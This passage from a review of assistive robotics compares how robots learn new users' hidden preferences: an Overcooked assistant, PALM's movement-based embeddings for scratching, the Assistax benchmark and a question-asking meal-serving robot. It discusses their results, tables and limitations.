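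Some of this success may come from the training reward, which gave the assistant extra points for useful tomato pickups and placements in the tomato kitchen. Half of this bonus was still in place when training ended. The appendix lists the bonus by kitchen, not by method, so the other assistants presumably received it too, and the comparison with them is probably fair.

Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30, 12 for each of five kitchens. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with all four assistants and ranked them, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score. In four kitchens, they clearly preferred the assistant trained with hidden rewards. In the fifth, a narrow ring where players block each other's way, they ranked another assistant above it.

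Scores improved in two kitchens, from at most 324 to 383 in one and from about 134 to 155 in the other, which is roughly one more soup per game. In two simpler kitchens, all four assistants scored about the same. In the tomato kitchen, the new assistant added a tomato to a pot already holding tomatoes an average of 1.4 times per game, while the others never did.

The assistant still maximizes the task reward, so it accommodates a preference only when doing so raises the score. Tomato soup earns points and a mixed soup earns nothing, so helping a partner who prefers tomato soup raises the score. A feeding robot trained this way could learn to be gentle with a user who pulls back from a fast spoon, but not with one who cannot. A designer could fix this by training the robot on each simulated partner's hidden reward instead, as in an assistance game.

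### Recognizing a person by how they move

The scratching robot in He and colleagues' 2022 work has the right reward in training, but it cannot observe where a new person itches. Their method, Prediction-based Assistive Latent Embedding (PALM), is based on the assumption that if the robot can predict how a person will move next, it has learned how that person differs from others.

A neural network called an encoder takes the last four time steps, including the robot's observations and both agents' actions, and compresses them into four numbers, z. A second network, the decoder, predicts the person's next action from z. Training minimizes

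‖predicted action − actual action‖² + c · KL,

where KL measures how far the distribution of z is from a standard bell curve, and c sets how much this counts. The second term keeps similar people close together in the space of possible z, so that a new person is more likely to land near people who resemble them. The robot's policy takes z as an input alongside the current observation.

The policy and the encoder learn together, both from the reward and by imitating expert robots. Each expert trained with one of the simulated people and had access to the location of that person's itch. He et al. found that this imitation was essential for the scratching task.

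PALM can adapt to a new person without a reward, because it can compare its predictions with what the person does. It collects 2,500 time steps of interaction, which took 150 seconds in the experiments. It then adjusts the encoder and decoder slightly to predict better, without changing the policy.

To test this, He and colleagues left some kinds of people out of training. In a simple reaching task, the robot moves a person towards a hidden target, and the test targets lie in a quarter of the circle that training never covered. For scratching, they divided the arm into four parts and reserved itches in one part for testing. The hardest version also varies how active people are. A less active person tends to hold the arm still and expose the itch, while a more active one may try to scratch it. They compare their method with a network that has memory but no z, and report scores as fractions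 of the reward a robot with the hidden information would get.

| Task | People like those in training, PALM | New people, comparison | New people, PALM | New people, PALM after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Scratching, itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Scratching, itches anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Scratching, three activity levels | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

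With new people, PALM outperforms the comparison method in every row, but it still earns at most about half of what is possible. Adjusting to the person adds between 0.01 and 0.05. In three of the four rows, this gain is smaller than the standard deviation across the three training runs, so the benefit is uncertain. The benefit of predicting actions also varies. With itches along a line, a version without the prediction objective scored 0.50, slightly more than the 0.48 PALM scored before adjusting.

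He et al. warn that PALM works best with people similar to those it was trained with, and that it has no safe policy to fall back on when someone behaves unexpectedly. They also lack a systematic way to generate realistic simulated people.

Preference weights pose a further problem because a preference may not change anything the robot can see, whereas an itch changes how a person moves their arm. The user who dislikes force and the undemanding user both lean in to a fast spoon, so PALM would give them the same z, and more time with either would not help it tell them apart.

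### A benchmark for new preferences

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey et al., 2025, revised 2026) is the first benchmark for ad hoc teamwork with two physically simulated bodies in an assistive setting. It provides 630 simulated people for each of five tasks. They differ in their disabilities, the habits they picked up from the robot they trained with, and their preferences. The preferences include ranges of force and speed, and how much a person minds repeated new contacts, such as poking.

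In the main test, a robot trains with 5 of these people and then meets the other 625. Hinckeldey and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing the five who care most about speed for training, so many of the others have preferences the robot has not seen. The robot earns clearly less with the new people, almost entirely because it scores lower on the preference part of the reward. It can still do the task with them, but not in the way they like. The gap is much smaller if the robot trains with more people or if its training partners are chosen at random.

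Robots in *Assistax* observe the seven numbers that describe a person's preferences. The appendix mentions no exception for the test with new people, and Hinckeldey and colleagues describe the same arrangement in the version published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. The robot therefore already has a new person's preferences, and the test does not show whether it could work them out. The networks in this test also have no memory, so they could not gather evidence about a person over time.

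The gap is thus a failure to generalize. The network trains on only five settings of the seven numbers, so it has little chance to learn how each number should change its movements. This would also explain why a broader training set helps. The test does not measure how well a robot can infer hidden preferences.

In a real home, the robot would not have the seven numbers, and the effect of removing them is hard to predict. Removing them could not improve the best possible policy, but a network that has learned to respond badly to unfamiliar numbers might do better without them. Testing networks that have memory, both with and without the numbers, would show how much performance is lost from not knowing a person's preferences and how much from not knowing how to act on them.

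### Asking the person

If behaviour does not reveal a preference, the robot can ask about it. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a meal-serving robot that does this. For each bite, the robot solves a constraint satisfaction problem rather than maximizing a reward. This means choosing values for a set of variables so that every constraint holds. The variables include the plate's position, the arm's angles, the dipping sauce and the signal that the person is ready.

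Engineers write fixed constraints that rule out collisions and impossible movements. Many solutions usually remain, and the robot uses personal constraints to choose among them. One personal constraint limits how much the arm may block the person's view, and the robot learns the threshold by asking whether the view is blocked. For sauces, a language model summarizes the person's answers so far and uses the summary to predict whether they would like a given sauce with the next dish. When the robot is allowed to explore, it considers the options that meet the fixed constraints and picks the one whose outcome it is least sure about.

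The evidence comes mainly from an online study of 60 people aged 19 to 68, 13 of whom had been fed as adults. Participants imagined five meals, such as eating fries alone at a table or raw vegetables with a friend. Before each meal, they compared the personalized robot's choices with those of a robot that never learns, without being told which was which. Then they named their ideal sauce, ready signal and amount of talking, and judged from pictures whether the arm would block their view.

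From the second meal on, participants significantly preferred the personalized choices, and the robot's predictions of their answers became more accurate with each meal. Their tastes varied widely, with the 60 people giving 29 different sequences of sauces across the five meals.

This is much faster than the 50 answers per feature that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues needed from participants, though the questions are easier. A language model can guess that someone who chose ketchup for fries will want it for potato wedges, but it has no such basis for guessing how many newtons a person will tolerate on their lips. Participants also judged descriptions and pictures. Chan's work on people who are still learning their preferences suggests that someone who has never eaten with a robot's help may answer differently after a real meal. One participant had the fifth meal with a real robot, which moved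 the plate to keep the participant's view clear and later moved a drink for the same reason.

Unlike a weight, a personal constraint doesn't specify how much task reward to give up for comfort, so the robot needs a rule for when it cannot satisfy everyone's requirements at once. Silver and colleagues tested such rules in a simulated kitchen that often had too few ingredients for the meal the user wanted. A robot that dropped the personal constraints when necessary always served a meal, but met the user's preferences only 21% of the time. One that always enforced the constraints served a meal 31% of the time.

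In another simulation, the user's preferences shifted every 3,000 steps. A robot that kept all its old answers got steadily worse, while one that discarded them after each shift recovered quickly. This required knowing when each shift happened. Without that information, the robot had to discard its answers at regular intervals and relearn preferences that had not changed.

### What designers have to know beforehand

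All of these methods require designers to supply something before the robot meets a new person. The table compares what designers supply with what the robot can learn from that person, and lists who took part in the tests.

| Work | Supplied in advance | Learned from the new person | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoshnazar and colleagues | which behaviour varies, and over what range | when the partner starts to move | simulated partners |
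| Yu and colleagues | the events people may care about, and possible weights | what the partner is trying to do, from their actions | scripted partners, models of players, 60 people |
| He and colleagues | simulated people with different needs, a reward for each, expert robots | what kind of person this is, from their movements | simulated people |
| Hinckeldey and colleagues | simulated people, and each person's preferences as an input | nothing beyond the current observation | simulated people |
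| Silver and colleagues | a planner, safety constraints, the questions to ask, a language model | answers to those questions | simulated users, 60 people online, one of them with a real robot |

Every method in the table would fail with a person who dislikes hot food unless a designer had thought of temperature. To fix this omission in Silver and colleagues' robot, an engineer can add a question about temperature and a matching constraint. In the methods that rely on a simulated population, however, the engineer would have to give the simulated people the new preference and retrain the robot.

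Of the studies here, only the two with 60 people each tested adaptation on more than one real person. In one, people played a video game, and in the other they answered questions on a website. Neither measured whether a robot can learn how much force or spilled food a stranger will accept while being fed.
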